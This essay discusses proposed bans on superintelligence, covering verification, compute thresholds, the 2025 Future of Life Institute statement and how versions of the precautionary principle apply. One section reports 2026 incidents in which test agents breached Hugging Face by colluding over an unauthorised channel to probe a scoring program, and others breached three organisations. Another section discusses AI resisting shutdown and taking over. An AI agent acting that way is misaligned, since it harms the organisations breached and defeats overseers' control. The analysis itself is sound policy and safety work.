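# Banning advanced AI as a precaution, and what enforcing the ban would take

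## What a ban on advanced AI means and where the idea comes from

A ban on advanced AI would make it illegal to develop artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability. Scientists, campaigners and some legislators have asked for one, through national law or an international treaty. No government had enacted one by October 2026, though a British MP and two members of the US Congress had introduced bills in September.

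The proposals differ in what they forbid. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The bills of 2026 target superintelligence, and a law that banned only that would leave AGI legal, which could be a large gap. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of ideas for averting disaster, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out that an AGI need not be much smarter than a person to be dangerous, since it could run as many copies that coordinate better than people do.

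Proposals also differ in how long the ban would last. A *prohibition* has no end date, though it may state conditions for lifting it, while a *moratorium* is temporary from the start.

### The argument for a ban

The case for a ban has three steps. Advanced AI could do grave, irreversible harm. Governments should therefore forbid its development until its developers have shown that it is safe. The ban is worth having only if each country can see that its rivals are complying.

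Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with present methods and present understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a system with almost any goal will do better at it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so a powerful system could destroy people even if it were indifferent to them rather than hostile. Extinction would be irreversible. Even without extinction, a society that had handed most of its decisions to such systems might no longer be able to replace them.

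Experts disagree about how likely this is. Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher in surveys by the group AI Impacts gives about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the takeover risk is overblown and that the biggest danger is control of AI by a few. The 10% figure summarises judgements about an unprecedented event, so it deserves less weight than a measured frequency would. The argument for a ban can begin without a precise figure, though, because a much smaller chance of everyone dying would still be serious.

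Supporters of a ban put the burden of proof on developers. This is a form of the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against a serious possible harm. Some people may accept the danger and still reject a ban, for instance because they prefer regulation or think careful developers should build advanced AI before others do.

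The demand that rivals visibly keep the ban answers the *military necessity objection*, which is that states will refuse or break a ban because they cannot forgo a capability that a rival may secretly acquire. (This is unrelated to the rule of the same name in the law of war.) The economist James Miller, as reported by Sotala and Yampolskiy, argued that every nation might want to avoid a race to AGI, but most would still cheat on a treaty because cheating would be so easy to hide. A ban therefore depends heavily on *verification*, which covers all the ways parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. These range from satellite pictures to *on-site inspection*, in which foreign or international inspectors physically enter a facility.

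### How a frontier model is made

How companies build these systems determines what inspectors would look for. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Building one takes chips, a training run, algorithms and researchers, and a ban could restrict any of them.

The chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time, and AI companies install tens of thousands of them in data centres. Few factories can make them. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, thought regulators could take advantage of this because nobody could set up such a factory in secret. Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, wanted to go further by making new processors weaker and destroying existing ones, but he later concluded that nobody could restrict hardware effectively.

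The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During the training run, a program feeds it text and has it predict the next fragment, or token. The program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next prediction closer. After trillions of rounds, the model can write prose and computer code. Engineers then train it further on tasks such as mathematics problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

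One can estimate the size of a run in advance. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to make a guess, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the correction. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, would therefore take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in steady use, so 25,000 of them would finish the run in about 104 days, while a hundred would need 71 years. Many proposals rest on a *compute threshold*, a legal limit on the number of operations used to train a model, because with present methods a run above a high limit needs a building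 full of chips, which is hard to hide.

Algorithms are harder to inspect. They include the design of the model and the procedure for training it, and better ones achieve the same ability with fewer operations. A threshold on operations that is strict today may therefore be lax in a few years unless somebody keeps lowering it. The law could in principle bar researchers from certain experiments or publications, but some of that work needs little more than an office and a modest number of chips. A finished training run produces a file, which anyone who obtains it can copy and run on far less hardware than the training took, so a ban that failed once would be difficult to repair.

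### From Butler's letter to the statement of 2025

The wish to stop machines before they overtake people is much older than computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, wrote a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to the editor of The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that people were creating their own successors by improving machines day after day. He wanted his readers to destroy every machine, writing that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them".

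Butler predicted that machines, if left unchecked, would keep people as people keep horses and dogs. They would treat people kindly, and people would probably be better off than in their wild state, but he objected to the loss of human supremacy. Sotala and Yampolskiy overstate his prediction when they summarise it as a warning that machines would destroy humanity entirely. The letter is at least half a joke (it touches on courtship between steam engines), but Butler did foresee the objection that his war on machines was impossible, and he replied that if so, the servitude had already begun.

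Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the case in earnest in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000). He was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of molecules), and he thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030. All three fields could produce things that copy themselves, and knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with them, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. Joy rejected fleeing into space because it would leave most people behind and might bring the danger along. He rejected defensive shields because they would be about as dangerous as the technologies they were supposed to stop. He argued instead for what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the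 pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. In Joy's account, the reasoning was that such weapons are very hard to create but easy to duplicate afterwards, so a country that invents them ends up arming its enemies. By this account, the United States gained by abstaining, whatever its rivals did. The same reasoning applies only partly to AI. A country that doesn't build a superintelligence can't lose control of its own or have it stolen by spies, but it is still exposed to one that a rival builds and loses control of, so some check on the rival is still necessary.

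Joy saw this, and called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He wrote that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder verification becomes, in direct proportion. In 1945 the two were reasonably separable, and radioactivity made nuclear tests detectable. The newer technologies were thoroughly commercial. Checking them would take a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings, and companies would resist it to protect their secrets. Joy also counted on scientists to refuse dangerous work and to report colleagues who did not.

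Replies to Joy came quickly. Max More, a philosopher who champions the technological enhancement of human beings, objected on principle in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil. He placed Joy in a long line of theocrats and autocrats hostile to the free pursuit of knowledge. Sotala and Yampolskiy record a more practical objection from the sociologist James Hughes. He pointed out that countries that renounced biological weapons never renounced peaceful biology, including vaccines, and that no clear line separates safe AGI research from dangerous AGI research. A ban modeled on the weapons treaties would have to draw that line.

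Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed a sizeable literature in 2015 and judged relinquishment not viable. No one had ever permanently given up a general technology with as many uses as AGI would have, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change. They found the writer Bill McKibben's examples of relinquishment weak. China gave up seafaring in the 1400s but now has a navy, and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s but later fought in the Second World War. The pesticide DDT and the refrigerants called CFCs had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably has none. Some Western countries rejected genetically modified crops, but American farmers still planted them.

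The historical part of this verdict is hard to dispute, but it concerns giving something up permanently, and a ban with conditions for lifting it requires less. The theoretical part looks weaker now. Several of the writers in the survey assumed that a country could develop AGI unnoticed, with far less infrastructure than a nuclear programme needs. Frontier models have turned out to need vast numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, at least as long as better algorithms don't remove the need for them. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that cutting-edge research tends to require investments large enough to detect. They also favoured international regulation despite its difficulties, because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

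The idea reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. In March 2023 it circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley did not heed, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Also in 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, whose signatories ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for any particular measure. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

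Its new one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support for going ahead and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will work safely and keep the result under control. The copy of the institute's press release now on its site, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A developer would reach that threshold sooner than one set at essentially all tasks.

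AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures. The political range of the early signatories is more unusual than that total, which reflects reach more than expertise.

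The statement's supporters disagree about what it calls for. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presented it as a call for a moratorium. Russell denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it, in Hardin, as a requirement of adequate safety measures. The measure fits the definition of a prohibition because it has no end date and two conditions for lifting it. Much would depend on who decides whether a consensus is broad or public support is strong, which the statement does not specify. It also contains nothing on enforcement, which Joy had discussed for several paragraphs a quarter of a century earlier.

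### What AI can do at the end of 2026

These systems have meanwhile come much closer. In ten days of November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released new flagship models, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists with the vendors' own scores. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well a model operates a computer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside comparison on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. It ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but rates it poor at software engineering. The newsletter thezvi also describes Astra as uneven in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, saying that it solves extremely hard problems and is good at pleasing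 automated graders but often misses what its user wanted. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believes that he and Claude have found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though the claim was still unverified according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and go on to improve themselves. This is a forecast, and Wang's company has a stake in it. If he is right, models running on chips will do AI research, so a limit on chips would restrict the search for better algorithms as well as the training runs.

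## Whether the precautionary principle supports a ban

Regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because scientists had not proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent much of the damage. Advocates of the precautionary principle want governments to stop repeating this mistake. But they disagree about what the principle requires, and only some versions would support a ban on superintelligence.

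In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel (2014) divides every version of the principle into three parts: a *harm condition*, which sets how bad the threatened outcome must be; a *knowledge condition*, which sets how good the evidence for it must be; and the precaution to take if both conditions hold. Small changes in wording can greatly change what the principle requires. One of Steel's sample versions would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm, so a bare possibility of disaster would be enough to ban superintelligence. A milder version requires some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to such harm, and even then recommends only switching to a feasible alternative, so developers could carry on if none existed.

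### Four versions of the rule

Two of the best-known versions of the precautionary principle come from environmental policy. One is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. The other is the Wingspread statement, which came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contains both texts in full.

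The other two come from scholars who wanted a more exact principle. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for a narrow class of decisions, with conditions adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent critic of the principle's stronger forms, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defends a version of it for catastrophes.

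| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | There is a threat, though not full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to human health or the environment | There is a threat, though science has not fully established some causes and effects | Take precautions, and make whoever proposes the activity carry the burden of proof |
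| Gardiner | The rejected options could end unacceptably, and gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little | Likelihoods are unknown or extremely insecure, but the outcomes are realistic | Choose the option with the best worst case |
| Sunstein | Catastrophe | Catastrophe is possible, even if nobody can give its probability | Take special precautions against the worst case |

### What each version would license

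The Rio version removes one excuse for inaction, but it does not by itself justify any measure. A government still needs some other reason to think that testing, licensing or a ban would be worth its cost. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) called weak versions like this sensible. He has also called them trivial, because he thinks everyone already accepts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone does, since opponents of regulation have often argued from the lack of proof even when there was some evidence of harm. People make the same argument about AI. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a 2024 essay, Bengio reports hearing that it is too early to regulate AGI because nobody can know what it will look like. The Rio version would rule out that argument, but a government could still reject a ban because it cost too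 much.

The Wingspread version leads most naturally to licensing. Before building a system, a developer would have to show that it was safe to some set standard, which need not be absolute certainty, although critics often assume so. In practice, this could amount to a ban. Bengio writes that those who dismiss the danger can't offer a method for demonstrably controlling even current general-purpose systems, let alone a superintelligence. If that is still true, a licensing office that applied the standard faithfully would have to reject every application until someone found such a method.

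The campaign statement of October 2025 works in much the same way. It demands a scientific consensus on safety, which puts the burden of proof on developers. It also demands public support, which resembles the Wingspread requirement that the decision be open and democratic and include the people it affects. Placing the burden on developers also gives them a reason to investigate risks, whereas if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to look for harm. But a ban on superintelligence alone would need a higher threshold of harm than the Wingspread wording sets. That wording applies to any threat to health, so it would cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as well as a superintelligence.

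Sunstein's version of the principle supports taking action rather than waiting, but the action need not be a ban. He bases it on three observations: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and regulators sometimes face dangers to which they can't assign probabilities. All three apply to AI. They are reasons to correct for neglect, which a government could do with a ban, a licensing system or a large programme of safety research.

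His companion rule for irreversible harm is more relevant to the form a ban should take. When regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor buys an option. The idea goes back to 1974, when the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a reversible choice has extra value if the outcomes are uncertain, the uncertainty may shrink with time, and some of the alternatives are irreversible. A government that leaves a rainforest standing can still fell it in ten years, but can't reverse that decision afterwards. Likewise, a country can lift a ban on superintelligence, but nobody may be able to undo the creation of one. This favours a moratorium, or a prohibition with conditions for lifting it, over a permanent ban.

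Delaying advanced AI is worthwhile only if people learn something while they wait. A ban that also halted research on how to control AI would have the drawbacks of delay and little of the benefit. The value of waiting could also fall as algorithms improve. Delay also causes irreversible harm, since people who die of a disease during the ban can't benefit from a later cure.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that precautionary principles cannot be ranked on a scale from weak to strong, and their application to AI supports this. The Wingspread version applies far more easily than Gardiner's, but a developer can satisfy it with good enough proof. Gardiner's version rarely applies, but when it does, the size of the possible benefits makes no difference.

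### How maximin works, and when it yields a ban

Gardiner's rule uses *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is too cautious as a general policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the second is 99% certain to be worth 15.

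Gardiner's conditions are meant to exclude such cases, so an argument for a ban has to show that superintelligence meets them. It plausibly meets the condition that likelihoods are unknown. *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), an article on decisions without probabilities, mentions extinction through AI as a danger whose likelihood some people consider unknown. But someone who trusted researchers' probability estimates would not need maximin. Extinction is also plainly unacceptable.

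People disagree more about the condition that the gains matter little. Under a ban on superintelligence, the guaranteed minimum would be roughly the present world, including its existing AI systems. Bengio argues that even a quick doubling of life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom, and that humanity can wait a bit longer to cure cancer. A healthy person may accept this more easily than a cancer patient would. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On this reading, the patient's loss is real but doesn't defeat the case for precaution. Someone who would risk human extinction for a large enough gain will reject the condition, and Gardiner's rule gives that person no other reason for precaution.

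The table below applies maximin to a ban, using invented figures. The present world is worth 0, and a superintelligence under human control is worth 100. A disaster subtracts 1,000, and running a ban subtracts 10.

| | Superintelligence can be controlled | It can't be, and everyone would obey a ban | It can't be, and a rival would secretly break a ban | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
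| Ban | −10 | −10 | −1,010 | −1,010 |

If inspectors can rule out a secret project, the column for a broken ban drops out. The worst case is −1,000 without a ban and −10 with one, so maximin selects the ban, and would do so even if a controlled superintelligence were worth a million.

If a secret project remains possible, however, maximin narrowly selects no ban, because a ban that fails leaves the world with both the disaster and the burdens of the ban. This is a strange result, since the ban might have made disaster far less likely. But maximin ignores likelihoods, so reducing a danger without removing it doesn't count in a precaution's favor. Gardiner's version avoids this result because it applies only if the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, and a ban that might end in disaster doesn't meet that condition.

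The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a similar problem with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, fail, or prove unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway. It would also do some harm to the animals that drink there. Hansson sets the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is therefore −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin means leaving the lake alone.

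A rival rule called *minimax regret* recommends treatment. It compares each result with the best achievable in the same circumstances and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it. In the table on superintelligence, it is 110 with a ban and 990 without one, so minimax regret selects the ban even though the ban may fail. But it would reject the ban if a controlled superintelligence were worth more than 980. Steel objects that a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical with two rules that contradict each other. Here, the choice between those rules would decide whether to have an imperfect ban.

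The maximin argument for a ban is straightforward only if there are no secret projects. Bengio makes the same point. If the world had perfectly solved its coordination problem, he writes, it wouldn't strictly need to know how to control AI. It could "collectively apply the precautionary principle" and refrain everywhere from experiments with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI. But he adds that humanity consists of many wills and many competing countries and companies. Under Gardiner's conditions, only realistic outcomes count, so a good but imperfect solution could be enough. Inspection would have to make a secret superintelligence so hard to build that planners could reasonably disregard the possibility.

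*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for attending closely to the worst case. One is *ambiguity-aversion*, the view that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is *risk-avoidance*, which gives bad outcomes extra weight because they are bad. Buchak concludes that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If ambiguity were the only reason for a ban, the case for it would weaken as soon as researchers could estimate the danger well, even if their estimate were alarming, whereas a case based on risk-avoidance could still hold.

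### What the incidents of 2026 add to the evidence

Every version of the precautionary principle has a knowledge condition. In 2025, Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site of the University of Texas, judged that AI met the harm condition but doubted that it met the knowledge condition, because experts disagreed so strongly. The evidence on AI came mostly from theory and laboratory studies until events in 2026 supplied another kind.

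In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The attack's apparent purpose was mainly to work out how the test's scoring program operated. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

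These incidents show that AI agents can exceed their authorised limits without anyone intending it, and do real damage during an ordinary assignment. Two leading developers failed to contain their own systems. Both breaches happened during testing, so rules that applied only to finished products would have come too late. The agents at OpenAI also coordinated in large numbers, which theorists had expected of more advanced systems.

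These incidents are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. The agents were doing hacking exercises, which required them to break into computers, and at Anthropic people had set up the tests wrongly. Neither case reveals a lasting aim of gaining power or getting rid of people. The developers also discovered what had happened and could respond, though OpenAI took about a week after the attack to trace it to its own agents.

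Evidence from these systems may overstate or understate the danger from far more capable ones. A more capable system might understand better what its operators want and stay within bounds, or it might find more ways out and hide them more effectively. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they extrapolate from animals to people, and they usually divide the dose that animals tolerate by 100. Nobody has a comparable factor for intelligence. The safest inference is that if the tendency to overstep stays the same while ability grows, the damage will grow too. That is enough for the Rio and Wingspread versions, which require only a credible threat. For Gardiner's version, the incidents make loss of control a realistic outcome, but the step from there to extinction still depends mostly on argument.

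### The objection that precaution forbids a ban as well

Sunstein's best-known criticism is of a strong form of the principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Because regulation also creates possible risks, the strong form forbids both regulating and not regulating, which leaves a government paralysed. Ethics Unwrapped applies this to AI, pointing out that strict rules could deprive society of benefits in areas such as vaccine development and protein modelling. Sunstein suspects that people overlook such missed benefits because they feel losses more sharply than gains of the same size.

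The examples from medicine are weaker objections to a ban on superintelligence than they seem, because existing AI has already contributed in both areas and would remain legal under such a ban. But the logical problem remains, and Steel finds several common replies to it inadequate. One is to ignore dangers that lack some minimum of evidence, but the harms of the precaution may also meet that minimum. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics against infection and disregards the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving a plausible harm out of the decision. A third reply is that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, but a regulation is itself an act of government and may do harm.

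Steel's solution is a test he calls *consistency*. A version of the principle can justify a precaution only if it doesn't also recommend against that precaution. To find a usable version, one chooses a safety target, counts any failure to reach it as the harm, and then picks the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice.

A ban on superintelligence fails this test if the target is to avoid serious harm to health, because delaying new medicines could also cause such harm. The target has to be higher, for instance that humanity survives and remains able to govern itself, which delayed medicines don't threaten. The knowledge condition also has to be stricter. If bare possibility were enough, someone could object that a superintelligence might be the only way to deflect some future asteroid. Requiring a credible mechanism with some supporting evidence would still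 include the danger of uncontrolled AI but exclude most such objections.

Some dangers of a ban would still meet the higher standard. A war between nuclear powers to enforce it could threaten humanity's survival, and permanent worldwide surveillance could end self-government. Both dangers have obvious mechanisms and some precedent. Steel uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to show how the test might work: if no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war, the principle can't justify one. A ban that depended on war or total surveillance would fail in the same way. A ban that states accept and that inspectors can check at a limited number of sites is much more likely to pass.

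The historical record is another reason to doubt that precaution usually backfires. Steel reviewed cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly narrow, did little harm and were easy to reverse. The United States, for example, required a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Harmful delay was the more common error, because the people who profit from an activity are often influential while its victims are scattered or not yet born. This pattern fits AI, where a few rich companies stand to gain. But a ban on superintelligence would be a far larger step than a warning label, so the record is better evidence against waiting than for a ban.

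Critics such as the risk analyst John Graham argue that societies become safer through trial and error, and that precaution disrupts this process. This is true of cars and aircraft, whose designers learned from crashes. It is also true of AI, up to the point where an error could leave nobody able to correct it. The incidents of 2026 may turn out to be ordinary errors that people can learn from.

### The objection that any imaginable harm wins

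Defenders of the precautionary principle require that a harm be plausible before it can justify a ban. Without this requirement, it seems that anyone could have anything banned by imagining a terrible enough outcome, since uncertainty about the harm would be no defence. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster traces the requirement under several names. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes serves the same purpose.

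When nobody can say how probable a threat is, the philosopher David Resnik proposes judging its plausibility by the standards scientists apply to untested hypotheses, including coherence, explanatory power, precedent and analogy. The hypothesis that people could lose control of a superintelligence does fairly well by these standards. A superintelligence's incentive to avoid being switched off provides a mechanism. Bengio offers the European conquest of the Americas as an analogy, because the side with much better technology inflicted catastrophe on the other. The incidents of 2026 are a precedent for a small part of the hypothesis.

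Some experts remain unconvinced, which should lower anyone's confidence in the threat but doesn't make it implausible. Ethics Unwrapped goes too far in treating expert disagreement as grounds for doubting that the knowledge condition is met, because a rule that waited for agreement would bring back the paralysis that the Rio version was written to prevent. The plausibility requirement does count against scenarios in which a superintelligence kills everyone by one specific, exotic means. The case for a ban is stronger if it rests on loss of control in general.

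### Whether something less than a ban would do

Steel points out that a ban is only one of the responses open to a believer in precaution. His idea of proportionality requires precautions to be *efficient* as well as consistent, so the less costly of two consistent precautions is preferable. A ban is therefore justified only if less costly measures would not meet the target.

Many people who accept the worst-case argument support regulation but not a ban. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls AI a prime candidate for a maximin approach and argues on that basis for regulating before anyone can quantify the costs and benefits. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024), a Washington think tank, would regulate less. It considers frameworks derived from the precautionary principle badly suited to large language models and prefers case-by-case rules for particular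 applications.

Rules for applications make sense for a system that gives medical or legal advice, because the harm comes from a particular use, but they don't fit a danger that arises while a developer is training or testing a system, before it has any application. Compulsory testing fits better, but an evaluator has to run the system to learn what it does, and the breaches in 2026 occurred during such tests. That risk is tolerable for present systems, but testing a superintelligence might cause the accident that the test was meant to prevent.

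Licensing is the most serious alternative to a ban. As long as nobody can prove safety, it could achieve everything a ban does, and it would let a safe design through without new legislation. But it is easier to erode, because a licensing office can lower its standard gradually under pressure from companies, while a legislature would have to repeal a ban openly. A narrow ban would also be more efficient than a broad one, because it could exempt specialised systems that design drugs or predict the shapes of proteins, which could deliver part of what people hope for from superintelligence.

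How narrow the ban can be depends on how much warning there would be before superintelligence. Bengio argues that once AI matches the best human AI researchers, progress from AGI to superintelligence might take months, whereas laws and treaties take years. If he is right, measures that start only when superintelligence is close would come too late. The least restrictive precaution that still worked would then be a ban with a lower threshold, at the point where AI can do AI research without people. That ban would also forgo some of the benefits of AGI. If progress is slower, governments could license AGI and ban only what comes after it.

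## What humanity stands to lose, and what the public says

The case for a ban need not rest on the risk of extinction. Even if engineers learned to make a superintelligence reliably do what its owners wanted, most people could still lose any real say in how their societies work, and perhaps much of their reason for making an effort. Several writers argue that this loss would fall on all of humanity, so no company or country is entitled to risk it on everyone's behalf.

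### Self-government

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks companies and governments are racing to build AGI because they mistakenly expect it to give them power. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) predicts that AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". Superintelligent machines could work hundreds of times faster than the people nominally in charge, who would be approving plans they had no time to understand. He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if developers solved *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people want.

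Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a slower route to the same outcome. Machines that work better and more cheaply than people take over more jobs, along with the decisions those jobs involve. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to check each trade. At the time of the survey, the US military wanted the operators of armed robots to stop authorising each attack and step in only if something went wrong. Each of these steps may be sensible, but nobody votes on their combined effect.

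Citizens also have influence because governments and employers need them. A ruler who depends on workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and AGI could end that dependence. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare people to Britain's working horses, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because engines could do the work for less than it cost to feed a horse.

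Unlike horses, people own property, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks this may be enough to protect them. If AGIs obey the law, humanity could live like a pensioner on a small share of much greater total wealth. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that AGIs would keep respecting the property of people they had no use for. They add that a much cleverer trading partner could strip people of their assets through legal deals. Even if Hanson is right and people stay comfortable, his scheme would not keep them in charge.

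How strongly this supports a ban depends on which loss one fears. If the worry is that a few companies would own advanced AI that does what they want, public ownership or competition law might address it with fewer drawbacks. A ban makes more sense if nobody could control the AI for long, whoever owned it. Aguirre believes nobody could, mainly on the grounds that people can't control what they can neither understand nor predict. That argument is too hasty, because voters and shareholders keep some control over experts they don't understand by dismissing them. The slow handover of control to AI is the more convincing danger, because it requires only that people keep choosing whatever is cheaper and faster.

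### Aguirre's alternative: AI as a tool

Aguirre would keep developing AI tools but leave AGI unbuilt, which he defines as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist can still be harmless, because it does nothing else. An assistant that can discuss any subject may be safe enough if a person approves whatever it does. Aguirre expects such tools to transform medicine and science. He would enforce the restriction on AGI partly by limiting computation. He accepts that humanity may one day choose to build more autonomous systems, once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely.

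If this worked, humanity would lose much less from a ban. But owners have strong reasons to turn a tool into something that acts by itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that this applies to systems that only answer questions. A bank that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't, and the same pressure exists in war. Recent events support their argument. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Developers would now have to give up a profitable product, which is harder than never developing it.

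There is also no clear line between narrow AI and AGI, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in work cited by Sotala and Yampolskiy. Aguirre's definition improves on "human-level AI" because a law can at least restrict autonomy, for instance by requiring a person's approval for certain actions. But all three properties in his definition are matters of degree, so somebody would have to decide how much of each to allow.

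### Human-centred values and a meaningful life

Present law judges almost everything by human interests. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Yueh-Hsuan Weng and his co-authors argued that AGI would force society to replace these human-centred values with dual values, for robots as well as humans. If an owner wanted to switch off a machine that had some interest in staying on, for example, a court would have to weigh the owner's wishes against the machine's interest. To avoid such conflicts, Weng and his co-authors considered banning AGI, either permanently or until someone found a way to mediate them.

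Weng's argument for a ban is stronger than it first appears. One objection is that slave owners also had to give up values centred on themselves, and hardly anyone now regrets it. But enslaved people already existed and had claims that others were denying. A ban on AGI would deny nobody's claims, since it would prevent the second party to the conflict from existing. The argument still rests on the assumption that machines could have interests at all, and nobody knows whether they could.

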